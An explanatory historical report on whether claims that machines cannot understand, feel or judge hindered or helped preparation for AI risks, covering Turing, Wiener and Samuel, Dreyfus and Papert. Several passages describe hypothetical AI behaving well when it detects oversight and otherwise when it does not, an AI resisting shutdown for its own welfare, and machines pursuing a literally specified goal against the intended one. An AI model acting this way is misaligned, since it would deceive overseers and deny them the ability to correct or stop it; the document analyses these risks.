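# How claims that machines cannot understand, feel or judge have affected preparation for AI risks

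## Three kinds of claim about what machines cannot do

Since the first electronic computers ran in the 1940s, philosophers, scientists and public officials have argued that machines can never do certain things, such as originate an idea, understand a sentence, feel pain or pass judgement on a person. An *impossibility argument* is an argument that machines, or machines of a given kind, can never have some ability or mental state. Over the same decades, others warned that machines might become dangerous. This report examines whether confident claims about the limits of machines left people less prepared for the risks of AI, or better prepared. *Safety preparedness* means the research, money, staff, rules and public attention that go into preventing harm from AI before it happens.

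Claims about what machines cannot do can plausibly hinder or help preparation for AI risks, depending largely on which limit the critic has in mind. Someone who believes that no machine will ever plan or deceive has little reason to fund research on machines that do. But a critic who insists that a program does not understand its own output may stop a hospital from trusting the program too much.

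### Capability, mind and judgement

A *capability claim* holds that machines cannot perform some task, so one machine that performed the task would refute it. For example, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is mathematically impossible.

A *mind claim* is a claim that machines do not understand or feel, whatever they do. For example, the 2026 article *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* states that AI systems "do not think; they compute". Performance alone cannot refute this claim, because a believer can attribute any feat to computing.

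A *judgement claim* holds that machines cannot, or should not, make certain decisions about people, such as how to sentence an offender. Evidence can help show whether machines are able to make these decisions. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl compared trained experts with simple statistical methods at tasks such as predicting which criminals would reoffend. The statistical methods did better in 19 of 20 studies, according to *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook from the early 2000s. Such findings do not settle whether machines should make these decisions, because a person can accept that the formula predicts better and still hold that a human being must be responsible for the sentence.

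Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry separates "behavioral disabilities", which any competent observer could check, from "subjective disabilities", which only the subject could detect. In their chapter, Russell and Norvig separate the hypothesis that machines could act intelligently ("weak AI") from the hypothesis that such machines would really be thinking ("strong AI"). They report that most AI researchers take weak AI for granted and do not care about strong AI. They point out that English speakers do not say submarines swim, which makes no difference to naval engineers. Neither scheme covers judgement claims, which combine a factual question with a moral one.

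Claims of the same kind can differ in strength. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort 14 objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious, meaning that there would be "something it is like" to be that computer. Some objections only dispute the theory that computational organisation determines consciousness, and leave open that computers could be conscious on other grounds. Others point to practical obstacles. Only the strongest would rule out conscious digital computers entirely. The sorting also helps with claims about capability. Critics often argue that current AI methods lack something essential to general intelligence. Campero and colleagues observe that this could be taken to mean that every digital approach will fail, or to point towards one that will work. Someone planning for AI risks would draw opposite lessons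 from the two readings.

It also matters which machines the critic was looking at. Much early AI was *symbolic AI*, in which programmers wrote out knowledge and reasoning as explicit symbols and rules. MYCIN, for example, diagnosed blood infections with rules that its builders drew from interviews with expert diagnosticians. A *neural network* gets its behaviour from many numerical connections, which are adjusted by training, rather than from rules that people write. A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict text, and today's AI assistants and agents are built on such models. A sound objection to written rules may not apply to a trained network. This distinction matters when reading Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of symbolic AI.

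### Turing's list of objections

All three kinds of claim were familiar before John McCarthy and colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 research proposal. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing collected and answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He also replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

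The objection about originality came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". This is a capability claim because it concerns what machines can produce. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that a machine that learned from a teacher would not be doing only what people know how to order it to do. He also agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines of her day and had not ruled out originality in others.

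Turing's source for the objection from consciousness was the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". This is a mind claim, because the sonnet alone would not have satisfied Jefferson. Turing answered that, on the strictest version of this view, one can know that something thinks only by being it, so one could not know that other people think either. In practice, he wrote, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined a machine defending its choice of words in a sonnet to an examiner, and doubted that Jefferson would still call it "an easy contrivance". He granted that there was a mystery about consciousness but did not think it had to be solved before one could answer whether machines can think.

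Turing's list of "disabilities", things people said no machine would ever do, mixes the three kinds of claim. "Learn from experience" and "use words properly" are tasks, while "enjoy strawberries and cream" is an experience. Most claims that machines cannot judge concern the ability to "tell right from wrong". Turing thought people generalised to all machines from the ones they had seen, which were ugly, built for narrow purposes and useless for any other. He thought many of those limits came from small storage.

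The argument from "informality of behaviour" starts from a point that Turing accepted, that nobody can write rules of conduct for every circumstance. A driver may have a rule for a red light and a rule for a green one, and then meet a traffic light showing both. Critics inferred that people are not machines. Turing replied that people without complete rules of conduct, which they can consciously follow, might still be governed by laws of behaviour, the natural regularities that govern a body. Such laws would also be hard to spot. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. The objection is a capability claim, but it also gives a natural reason for judgement claims. If no set of rules covers every case, someone has to decide the remaining cases, and the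 critic wants a human to do it.

Another of the nine objections, which Turing called "heads in the sand", bears directly on preparedness. It holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot exist. Turing thought that people seldom put it so openly but that it affected most of those who considered the matter at all, and he offered them consolation instead of a refutation. But in a BBC talk in 1951 he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote". If Turing was right about his contemporaries, some of them believed that machines could not think partly because the belief eased their fear that machines could.

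Turing also noticed that critics change their claims when challenged. He wrote that if someone shows how a machine could do the supposedly impossible thing, the critic will find the method "rather base" because it is mechanical. If someone says that a machine has surprised them, the critic will credit the surprise to that person's own "creative mental act". In both cases, the machine's performance can no longer refute the claim. Anyone scoring an old prediction therefore has to establish what the critic, before machines succeeded, expected them to fail at.

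### Danger without inner experience

Whether an AI system is dangerous depends on what it can do and what it pursues, and it can pursue something without feeling any desire for it. Turing described teaching a machine with punishment signals, which make whatever shortly preceded them less likely to recur, and reward signals, which make whatever led up to them more likely to recur. He noted that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He added that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. He was answering Lovelace, not giving a warning, but together the two remarks describe a machine that steers towards rewarded results by means its teacher cannot see.

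*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the same reasoning to situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise facts about itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. Researchers study this ability through behaviour alone. A system with no experience could still behave well when it detects oversight and differently when it does not, so a mind claim can be true and have no bearing on danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, calls the question of sentience "completely irrelevant to the potential danger".

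People still often confuse the two questions, although the danger does not depend on consciousness. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attributes to believers in artificial general intelligence the view that machine consciousness is so plainly near that humanity must address the existential risk to it now. A reader who accepts that account, and then meets good reasons to doubt that machines are conscious, will naturally but wrongly conclude that there is no longer any reason to worry.

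A mind claim can bear on danger if someone adds the premise that some task requires understanding or consciousness. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, argued in 1989 that people need both true intelligence and consciousness to tell truth from falsity. With such a premise, the mind claim implies the capability claim that machines cannot do the task, which can be tested. If a machine does the task, either it has the mental state or the task never required it.

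Hoel (2026) adds a different qualification in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, which proposes building networks to which no credible theory of consciousness could apply. Hoel argues that an AI with good grounds to believe itself unconscious would have no self-centred reason to resist shutdown, while one that believed itself conscious might decide that its own welfare outweighed humanity's. Hoel offers reasoning rather than experimental evidence, and the argument depends more on what the machine or its owners believe than on whether the machine has experiences. It does show that opinions about machine minds could alter what a system pursues and what people allow it to do. But Hoel expects these benefits only from proof that a system is not conscious, so merely asserting that machines do not feel would not be enough. Even with such proof, Hoel accepts, deception,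 fast-growing capabilities and human misuse would remain dangers.

Capability claims, by contrast, bear directly on danger, because a machine that cannot do something cannot do the harm that requires it. Landgrebe and Smith therefore treat the fear that intelligent machines will "switch off" mankind as hyperbole, and their book is subtitled *AI without fear*. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that no model captures the complex system from which human intelligence arises, a living organism in its surroundings. Their formal argument is that developers of models that learn from data estimate the error on new cases from the average error on known examples, which works only if both come from the same distribution. In their view, this condition is never met for anything that human intelligence generates.

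They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show that a group's average can fail to describe what happens to its individual members. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. Yet in the long run almost every player's wealth shrinks toward zero, by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

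The last step of this argument is weak. A shift in the data removes the guarantee that a model will do well on new cases, but it does not establish that the model will do badly. People also learn from a past that differs from their future. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, but whether a machine could do the same is the question in dispute. To their credit, they concede that the faulty benchmarks they cite do not prove their thesis, and they make a prediction that test results could refute, which is that machines will fail on tests that developers keep renewing with unseen material. Even if their thesis were true, it would rule out only the harms that require general intelligence, and a narrower system could still have one dangerous skill.

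### From an argument to an effect

An argument about machines affects safety preparedness only if somebody acts on it. This could happen in four ways, each of which can either strengthen or weaken preparedness.

- **Money for AI itself.** The philosopher Kenneth Sayre, whom *Philosophical Foundations* quotes, wrote in 1993 that AI research on computational lines had no chance of durable results and that its funds should go elsewhere. Cuts of that kind might slow AI down and buy time, or leave fewer people who understand the technology when it arrives.
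- **Money for safety work.** A funder who thinks superintelligence (an AI far more able than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) impossible will not pay for research on controlling it. A funder who thinks present systems unreliable may pay to have them tested.
- **Law.** Legislators may reserve certain decisions for people, or may leave a danger out of a statute because experts have called it fantasy.
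- **Public concern.** People may relax, or they may worry about whether machines have feelings when they should worry about what machines can do.

To credit Sayre's recommendation with an effect, a historian would need to find a funder who moved money and gave Sayre's reason, or something close to it, in a report, in testimony or in private papers. The same standard applies to every claim of influence below. Somebody with a decision to make must have relied on the argument, and there must be evidence that they did. The timing must also fit, since an argument that appears after a budget cut cannot have caused it.

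An agency that drops a programme soon after a philosopher attacks it may have done so because the programme missed its targets or the agency ran short of money. Officials may also quote a critic to support a decision they had already made, much as Turing's contemporaries may have chosen whatever argument eased their dread. We therefore need to ask about the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if nobody had made or believed the argument, and keep it separate from both what the critic argued and what other people used the argument for. A critic who pointed out one program's limits is not responsible for an official who took the criticism as proof that all programs are harmless.

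This standard will miss real effects that nobody recorded, such as a student choosing another field because a respected professor had made AI look foolish.

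## Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation, 1960

In May 1960 Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* about machines that learn. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Four months later *Science* published a reply from Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program for playing checkers (draughts) improved with experience. Samuel's reply is the first clear case of someone answering a safety warning with an impossibility argument.

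Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with the belief, which he attributed to "the man in the street", that machines cannot be original because nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put into it. This was Lovelace's objection, which Turing had answered ten years earlier. According to Wiener, people took it to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could step in at any time and change its course, and many had therefore "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques". He did not name any of these people or point to a decision that the belief had changed, so his account is one well-placed observer's impression of public opinion.

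### Correction that comes too late

Wiener conceded that people can perhaps, sooner or later, understand the behaviour of any machine they build. But he worried that a machine might finish its task long before anyone worked out how it was doing it, and that criticism would then come too late to be useful. An off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because the brain receives no signals about the body's position.

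His evidence came from game-playing programs. Wiener explained how they learn in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book he finished in August 1963. A simple program scores each legal move by multiplying features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces by weights and adding the results. Suppose one move rates 5, 2 and 2 on these features and another rates 3, 5 and 4. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, the second move scores higher, by 63 to 61. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, the first scores higher, by 60 to 53. A learning program reviews finished games and shifts its weights towards those associated with winning. The programmer chose the features and the method of adjustment, but nobody chose the new weights or the resulting change of move.

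In his 1960 article, Wiener reported that checkers programs of this kind could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought such techniques leave designers and operators without an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions, which they would need to foresee harm in time to prevent it.

### Goals taken literally

Slow correction would matter less if the machine always did what its owner wanted. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could make enough unsaleable bottles to bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

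Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. Its programmers would have to use a war game whose rules define victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under the rules but sacrifice the nation's survival.

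Wiener found the same danger in old stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He had held this view since at least 1949, when he drafted an essay for the *New York Times* that the paper never ran. In the essay, which Pessimists Archive quotes in *The Original AI Doomer*, he predicted that machines would do what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else.

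### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied to Wiener in September 1960 that "a machine is not a genie" (collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from an occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

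Samuel's reply combines a claim about minds, that machines have no will, with the claim about capability that Wiener had rejected at the start of his 1960 article. Samuel was right that computers contain neither magic nor malice, and Wiener had given him some reason to say so. Wiener compared an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his Roman master, and wrote that the catastrophe that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler foresaw, in which machines take control of mankind, was coming nearer.

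But the warning does not depend on machines having a will, and Wiener did not think it did. In a February 1964 interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether machines could declare war and doom mankind. He replied that they would not do so "unless we create a setup by which they will". If people let machines outsmart them, he said, the result would be suicide rather than assassination.

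Samuel also missed the difference between the goal that a programmer specifies and the goal that the programmer intends. Wiener's factory makes surplus bottles because it is working exactly as instructed, so Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover it. The harm comes about through what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions": by following its rules, the machine derives from the stated goal some steps that the programmer never considered and would have refused. The result can be a disaster for the programmer even if all of the machine's intentions are, in Samuel's sense, the programmer's own.

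### The checkers program as a test

Samuel's own checkers program was the obvious test of his reply. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener accepted that the designer had built in the program's intelligence "in one sense", but denied that he had foreseen all its habits, because then he should have had no difficulty beating it. Wiener wrote that after a day or so of learning, the program beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period. Samuel was no expert at checkers, and with more instruction and practice he learned to win again. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* feature, reports instead that the program "now consistently beats him".

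Samuel's defeats by his own program do not prove that the program was original. The designer of an adding machine will lose to it at sums while understanding it perfectly. Samuel similarly told Burck that his program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique that a person could not know. But he also said that it did in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Nobody could check such an analysis before the program moved, which is the timing problem Wiener had described.

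Checkers could not test the other half of Wiener's warning. The rules define winning completely, so a program that wins has done what its programmer wanted. Wiener pointed out that choosing the goal is not a problem in such games, but becomes one where people have to judge whether the machine has succeeded. Samuel had spent years on a learning machine whose stated and intended goals were the same, which may help to explain why he did not see how they could differ.

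### Whether Samuel changed his mind

Samuel offered reassurance about AI even though he expected machines to achieve a great deal. The abstract of his 1962 paper *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* describes AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In the same paper he predicted that machines would outperform people in most forms of mental activity, according to the extract he read to an audience of AI researchers in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983). "The limitation is not in the machine but in man", he had written, and he concluded that people must be smarter than a machine to make it appear smarter than they are.

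Samuel told Burck in 1964 that programs would one day rewrite their own rules and that machines would design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. On this view, people keep control as machines become more capable, because both control and capability depend on human understanding. His checkers program does not support this view well. Samuel had to understand how a program could improve its play, but he did not have to understand checkers well enough to play as well as the finished program.

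Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. Researchers were already building devices whose connections grew stronger after successful responses, such as the Perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Samuel guessed that making a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

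Two decades later, Samuel (1981) had become harsher about Wiener. He wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that events had shown these fears to be "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good. The good record of computers was weak evidence against Wiener's fears, because his main concern in 1960 had been machines that learn. In his 1983 talk, Samuel complained that learning was still not noticeable in AI systems, and if few learning machines existed, their record could not show whether they were safe.

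In the same talk Samuel called computers "obedient servants", so he had not changed his mind on the main point in 23 years. He had left IBM in 1966, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, which makes it unlikely that he was only defending his employer's business.

Samuel's 1981 comments concern a 1952 paper in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers, partly because he thought they would always be far inferior to the brain. Samuel objected that Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible. If Samuel read him correctly, Wiener had himself once been reassured by a claim about what machines could not do. But the 1952 paper also attributed the danger to "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which fits what Wiener wrote about badly chosen goals both before and after it.

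### Press coverage and research, 1960 to 1965

Newspapers reported both sides. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping about Wiener headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil" and a 1960 page on which IBM experts say electronic brains offer no threat of taking over man's world.

Burck discussed the question at length in *Fortune* in 1964. He distinguished the fear of mass unemployment from the fears that computers would outclass people and that people would let computers make their decisions. He answered the fear of being outclassed largely with Samuel's argument. This is good evidence that the argument reached readers of a leading business magazine, but it does not show what they did about it.

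The same article includes an argument for caution based on the limits of machines. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. Because computers lacked human emotions and mixed motives, he thought their defects would become extremely important if people used them for military, moral or government decisions. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had argued in *Science* that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement. Burck thought their case one-sided and based on supposition, but added that only fools would not pause over it. He then took comfort that someone had given the warning, because he thought this showed that people were unlikely to overlook it.

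Burck wrote that military and computer experts were already studying the problems raised by the speed of the machines. Wiener called for an independent study of systems that combine people and machines, and believed one was "already under way". Neither named a project or a funder, or described research on how to give a learning machine the goal its owner really intends. There is no sign that anyone paid for such research in these years.

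Most of the public argument about automation concerned jobs. More than 500 newspapers and magazines discussed "The Triple Revolution", a statement by 34 prominent Americans that dealt mainly with automation and unemployment, according to Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*. The proposed remedies also addressed unemployment. The union leader Walter Reuther pressed for job training and aid to distressed communities, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). Wiener also called unemployment from automation "a very vital difficulty of modern society".

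The British mathematician I. J. Good extended the argument about capability in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Samuel had also imagined machines designing more powerful machines, but he expected people to remain in control because they would have to supply the understanding at each stage. In Good's argument, people have to supply it only for the first ultraintelligent machine.

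Good did mention control, in the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. But his abstract is about how to build the machine. He thought researchers needed a better understanding of the brain or of human thought to do this, and he offered a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory to help.

The evidence does not establish that Samuel's reply caused the lack of research on Wiener's problem. Wiener had described the dismissive belief as common before Samuel defended it in print, and there is no evidence that a funder turned down such research for Samuel's reasons. Unemployment was a more immediate concern, and the learning machines Wiener could cite mostly played board games. Wiener died in March 1964, a month after the *U.S. News & World Report* interview, leaving the warning without its best-known advocate.

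## Dreyfus's case against digital computers, 1965 to 1992

Samuel expected machines to outperform people at most mental work and saw no danger in it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), denied that digital computers would reach that level. Dreyfus (1965) argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that they were probably already close to the limit of the intelligent behaviour that anyone could program into them.

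The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California, published the paper in December 1965. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Paul Armer, who hired Dreyfus, had expected an impartial critic and delayed publication. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer eventually decided that disliking the paper's conclusion was no reason to withhold it, and the paper sold widely.

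Dreyfus made a claim about what digital computers could do. He asked how far programmers could get them to do simple things that children and some animals do, such as playing games, solving easy problems, reading sentences and recognising patterns. He set aside whether robots could fall in love or be conscious.

### Simon's predictions and the record by 1965

Dreyfus began with a 1957 speech in which Simon announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

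With two years left, Dreyfus compared these predictions with published results. In chess, a program at Los Alamos had played legal but poor games on a six-by-six board in 1956. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw then wrote a more elaborate program, which lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Dreyfus saw no progress in nine years except that machines now played badly on a full-sized board. He did give Samuel credit for a checkers program that had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

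Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and later disappointment in problem solving. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic logic text, and their General Problem Solver could work out how to get three missionaries and three cannibals safely across a river. But in 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved. Another program had proved a theorem that schoolchildren learn, that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised its proof as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

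Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in the decade after researchers built the first mechanical dictionary, and two of the field's leading figures, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Anthony Oettinger, had become pessimistic. Pattern recognition programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and read hand-printed letters, but a program that found the distinguishing features itself had handled only five letters.

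This record is good evidence that some AI researchers had promised too much. It is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because a young field can stall for lack of faster machines or better ideas. Dreyfus therefore tried to explain why all four fields had stalled together.

### Three things people do

Dreyfus argued that people use three abilities to avoid the difficulties that cause programs to fail. He called these abilities uniquely human forms of information processing.

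One is *fringe consciousness*, the use of cues that a person does not attend to. Dreyfus examined a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, and then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking one possibility after another, because players consider fewer than 100 positions per move. He thought cues from across the board had made the rook stand out, much as a person may notice a ticking clock only when it stops. Simon's group supposed that players search unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if the unconscious search was so fast and accurate, the player then switched to a slow and awkward conscious one.

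Another is telling the essential from the accidental. Newell and Simon had compared the steps GPS took on a logic problem with a student's own account of solving it, and recorded five discrepancies. At one point the student saw that a step had been a mistake and went back to correct it, which GPS could not do. To help a program plan, the researchers had sorted twelve rules of logic into eight that make large changes to a formula and four that make small ones. Dreyfus replied that this sorting was the real insight into the problem, and that people had supplied it before the programming began.

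The last is *ambiguity tolerance*, the ability to make a meaning as precise as the situation needs and no more. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Dreyfus borrowed Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could work this out, since it would need an encyclopedia of everything people know.

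### Three arguments for a permanent limit

None of this rules out a program reaching the same results another way, and Dreyfus accepted that he could not say how close clever programming might come. He based his case for a permanent limit on the information itself, arguing that a digital computer can process only facts that someone has made explicit and unambiguous, and that everyday life does not supply facts in that form. He argued that any attempt to get round this problem fails in one of three ways.

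Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just fought with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. Dreyfus argued that a program could never finish examining the infinity of facts that might matter, and that if it left some out in advance, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. He thought people avoid this problem because such possibilities stay on the fringe of consciousness until they matter.

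*The regress of plans.* Dreyfus argued that before a program can solve a messy problem, something must determine which facts and operations are essential. If the programmer does not, a planning program must. But the planning program must also separate the essential from the inessential, so it needs a higher planning program, and so on without end. People avoid this regress, he argued, because their needs guide them. A need often starts as a vague dissatisfaction, and people learn what they wanted only when they find what relieves it.

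*The circle of context.* A chess program needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on whether an enemy piece attacks it, what defends its square, whether the capture would expose a king, who is ahead and whether either side can force checkmate. To define some of these factors, the programmer has to say which pieces are in danger, so the definition is circular. He can avoid this with a crude definition, but then the program plays crudely. A human player makes the idea of danger only as exact as the next move requires.

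These arguments identify real difficulties but do not show that they cannot be overcome. The regress ends if a program can learn from experience what matters. Dreyfus answered that learning from experience already requires a sense of what is essential. Samuel's checkers program is a partial counterexample, because it learned how much weight to give each feature, although Samuel had chosen the features. The circle of context rules out only a perfect definition of danger. Dreyfus conceded that it was unclear how complete the definition had to be for a program to play good or even mediocre chess.

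Dreyfus conceded that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information. His objections to simulating a brain were practical. He thought that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them even for the simplest reaction would take a prohibitive amount of time. The limit he claimed therefore applies to programs that handle facts, words and chess positions directly, not to everything a digital computer could conceivably calculate.

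### The forecast for each kind of activity

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas, according to how much they depend on the three human abilities.

| Area | What belongs there | What Dreyfus expected |
|---|---|---|
| I. Association | Learning nonsense syllables, finding a way through a maze by trial and error, translating word by word | Computers can do it |
| II. Non-formal | Guessing riddles, solving open-ended problems, translating and using everyday language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" |
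| III. Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, proofs in branches of mathematics with a mechanical method, reading a typed page | Further progress |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, Go, complicated planning problems, proofs in branches of mathematics without a mechanical method, finding complex patterns in noise | Success only to a small extent |

Chess and Go have exact rules, so in principle a machine could work them out completely. Dreyfus put them in Area IV because the number of possible continuations grows too fast for a machine to do this in practice. Programmers had to make their programs discard most lines of play, and he thought the programs could not choose well which lines to discard without the human abilities.

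Dreyfus thought the stagnation he had described suggested that "the boundary is near", and he wrote that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. For the short run, he recommended pairing people with computers. He thought a chess player who picked out the promising part of the board and let a machine count out the moves would be a formidable opponent.

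Dreyfus made an exception for machines of a different kind. He argued that progress in Areas II and IV would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. He cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities instead of sequences of operations on numbers. Dreyfus also mentioned a possible analogue computer made of chemical solutions. In 1965 his exception depended on the type of machine, and he wrote that whatever mastered Area II could not be a digital computer.

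### Papert's reply

In January 1968 the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert answered with a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He distinguished three claims that Dreyfus tended to treat as one: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that research has stagnated, and that the limit is close to what programs can already do. Papert pointed out that even if a limit existed, it would have no bearing on research until someone said where it was.

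Papert replied to the horse-racing example that people also leave out facts that turn out to matter. Anyone who is not superhumanly well informed will sometimes do worse than another intelligent person. He concluded that Dreyfus had shown at most that machines cannot have infallible intelligence, which people don't have either. This is a sound reply to the argument as Dreyfus stated it, but it does not explain how people so often pick out the right facts. Dreyfus later built his case on that ability.

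Papert also criticised Dreyfus for ignoring the size of computers. If programs failed on the "puny machines" of the 1950s, he asked, what would happen on a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity? He illustrated the point with chess and checkers. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position and a checkers player about 7, so looking ahead six moves means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences in chess and 7⁶, or about 118,000, in checkers. The gap is enormous, but faster machines and better methods of selection could narrow it because it is a gap in quantity. Dreyfus had written that the difference between simple and complex formal systems "need not be absolute", but held that in practice it became a difference in kind.

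Papert was less convincing when he denied that AI had stagnated. He compared it to aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes and their successors worked on specialised problems, which an outsider might not recognise as progress. The comparison is reasonable, but anyone could use it to excuse a field that really had stalled.

### The game against Mac Hack

Papert's most famous evidence was a chess game he arranged in 1967 between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus played white and lost in 37 moves, according to the game record in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. A computing newsletter printed the game beside Dreyfus's statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not predicting the future.

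Some retellings make the defeat more embarrassing than it was. *MacHack Attack*, for example, says Dreyfus claimed that no program could beat even a ten-year-old at chess. The 1965 paper reports that one program had lost to a ten-year-old, but it does not claim that no program could beat one.

Neither player was strong. Mac Hack scored half a point from five games in its first tournament, in January 1967, and received a provisional rating of 1239, according to a contemporary report reproduced by Chess for All Ages (2017). The Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) puts the program's 1967 rating at 1400, the level of a good high-school player. Dreyfus later called himself a rank amateur, according to *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017), and the CASTAC blog reports that Greenblatt did not think him a particularly good player.

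The game is therefore no evidence about language, common sense or even expert chess. Mac Hack was very far from the world championship that Simon had predicted for that year. But the game damaged one part of Dreyfus's argument. His sentence accurately described the programs of 1965, but he had also used it as evidence that the boundary was near, and within two years a better program had appeared on an ordinary digital computer.

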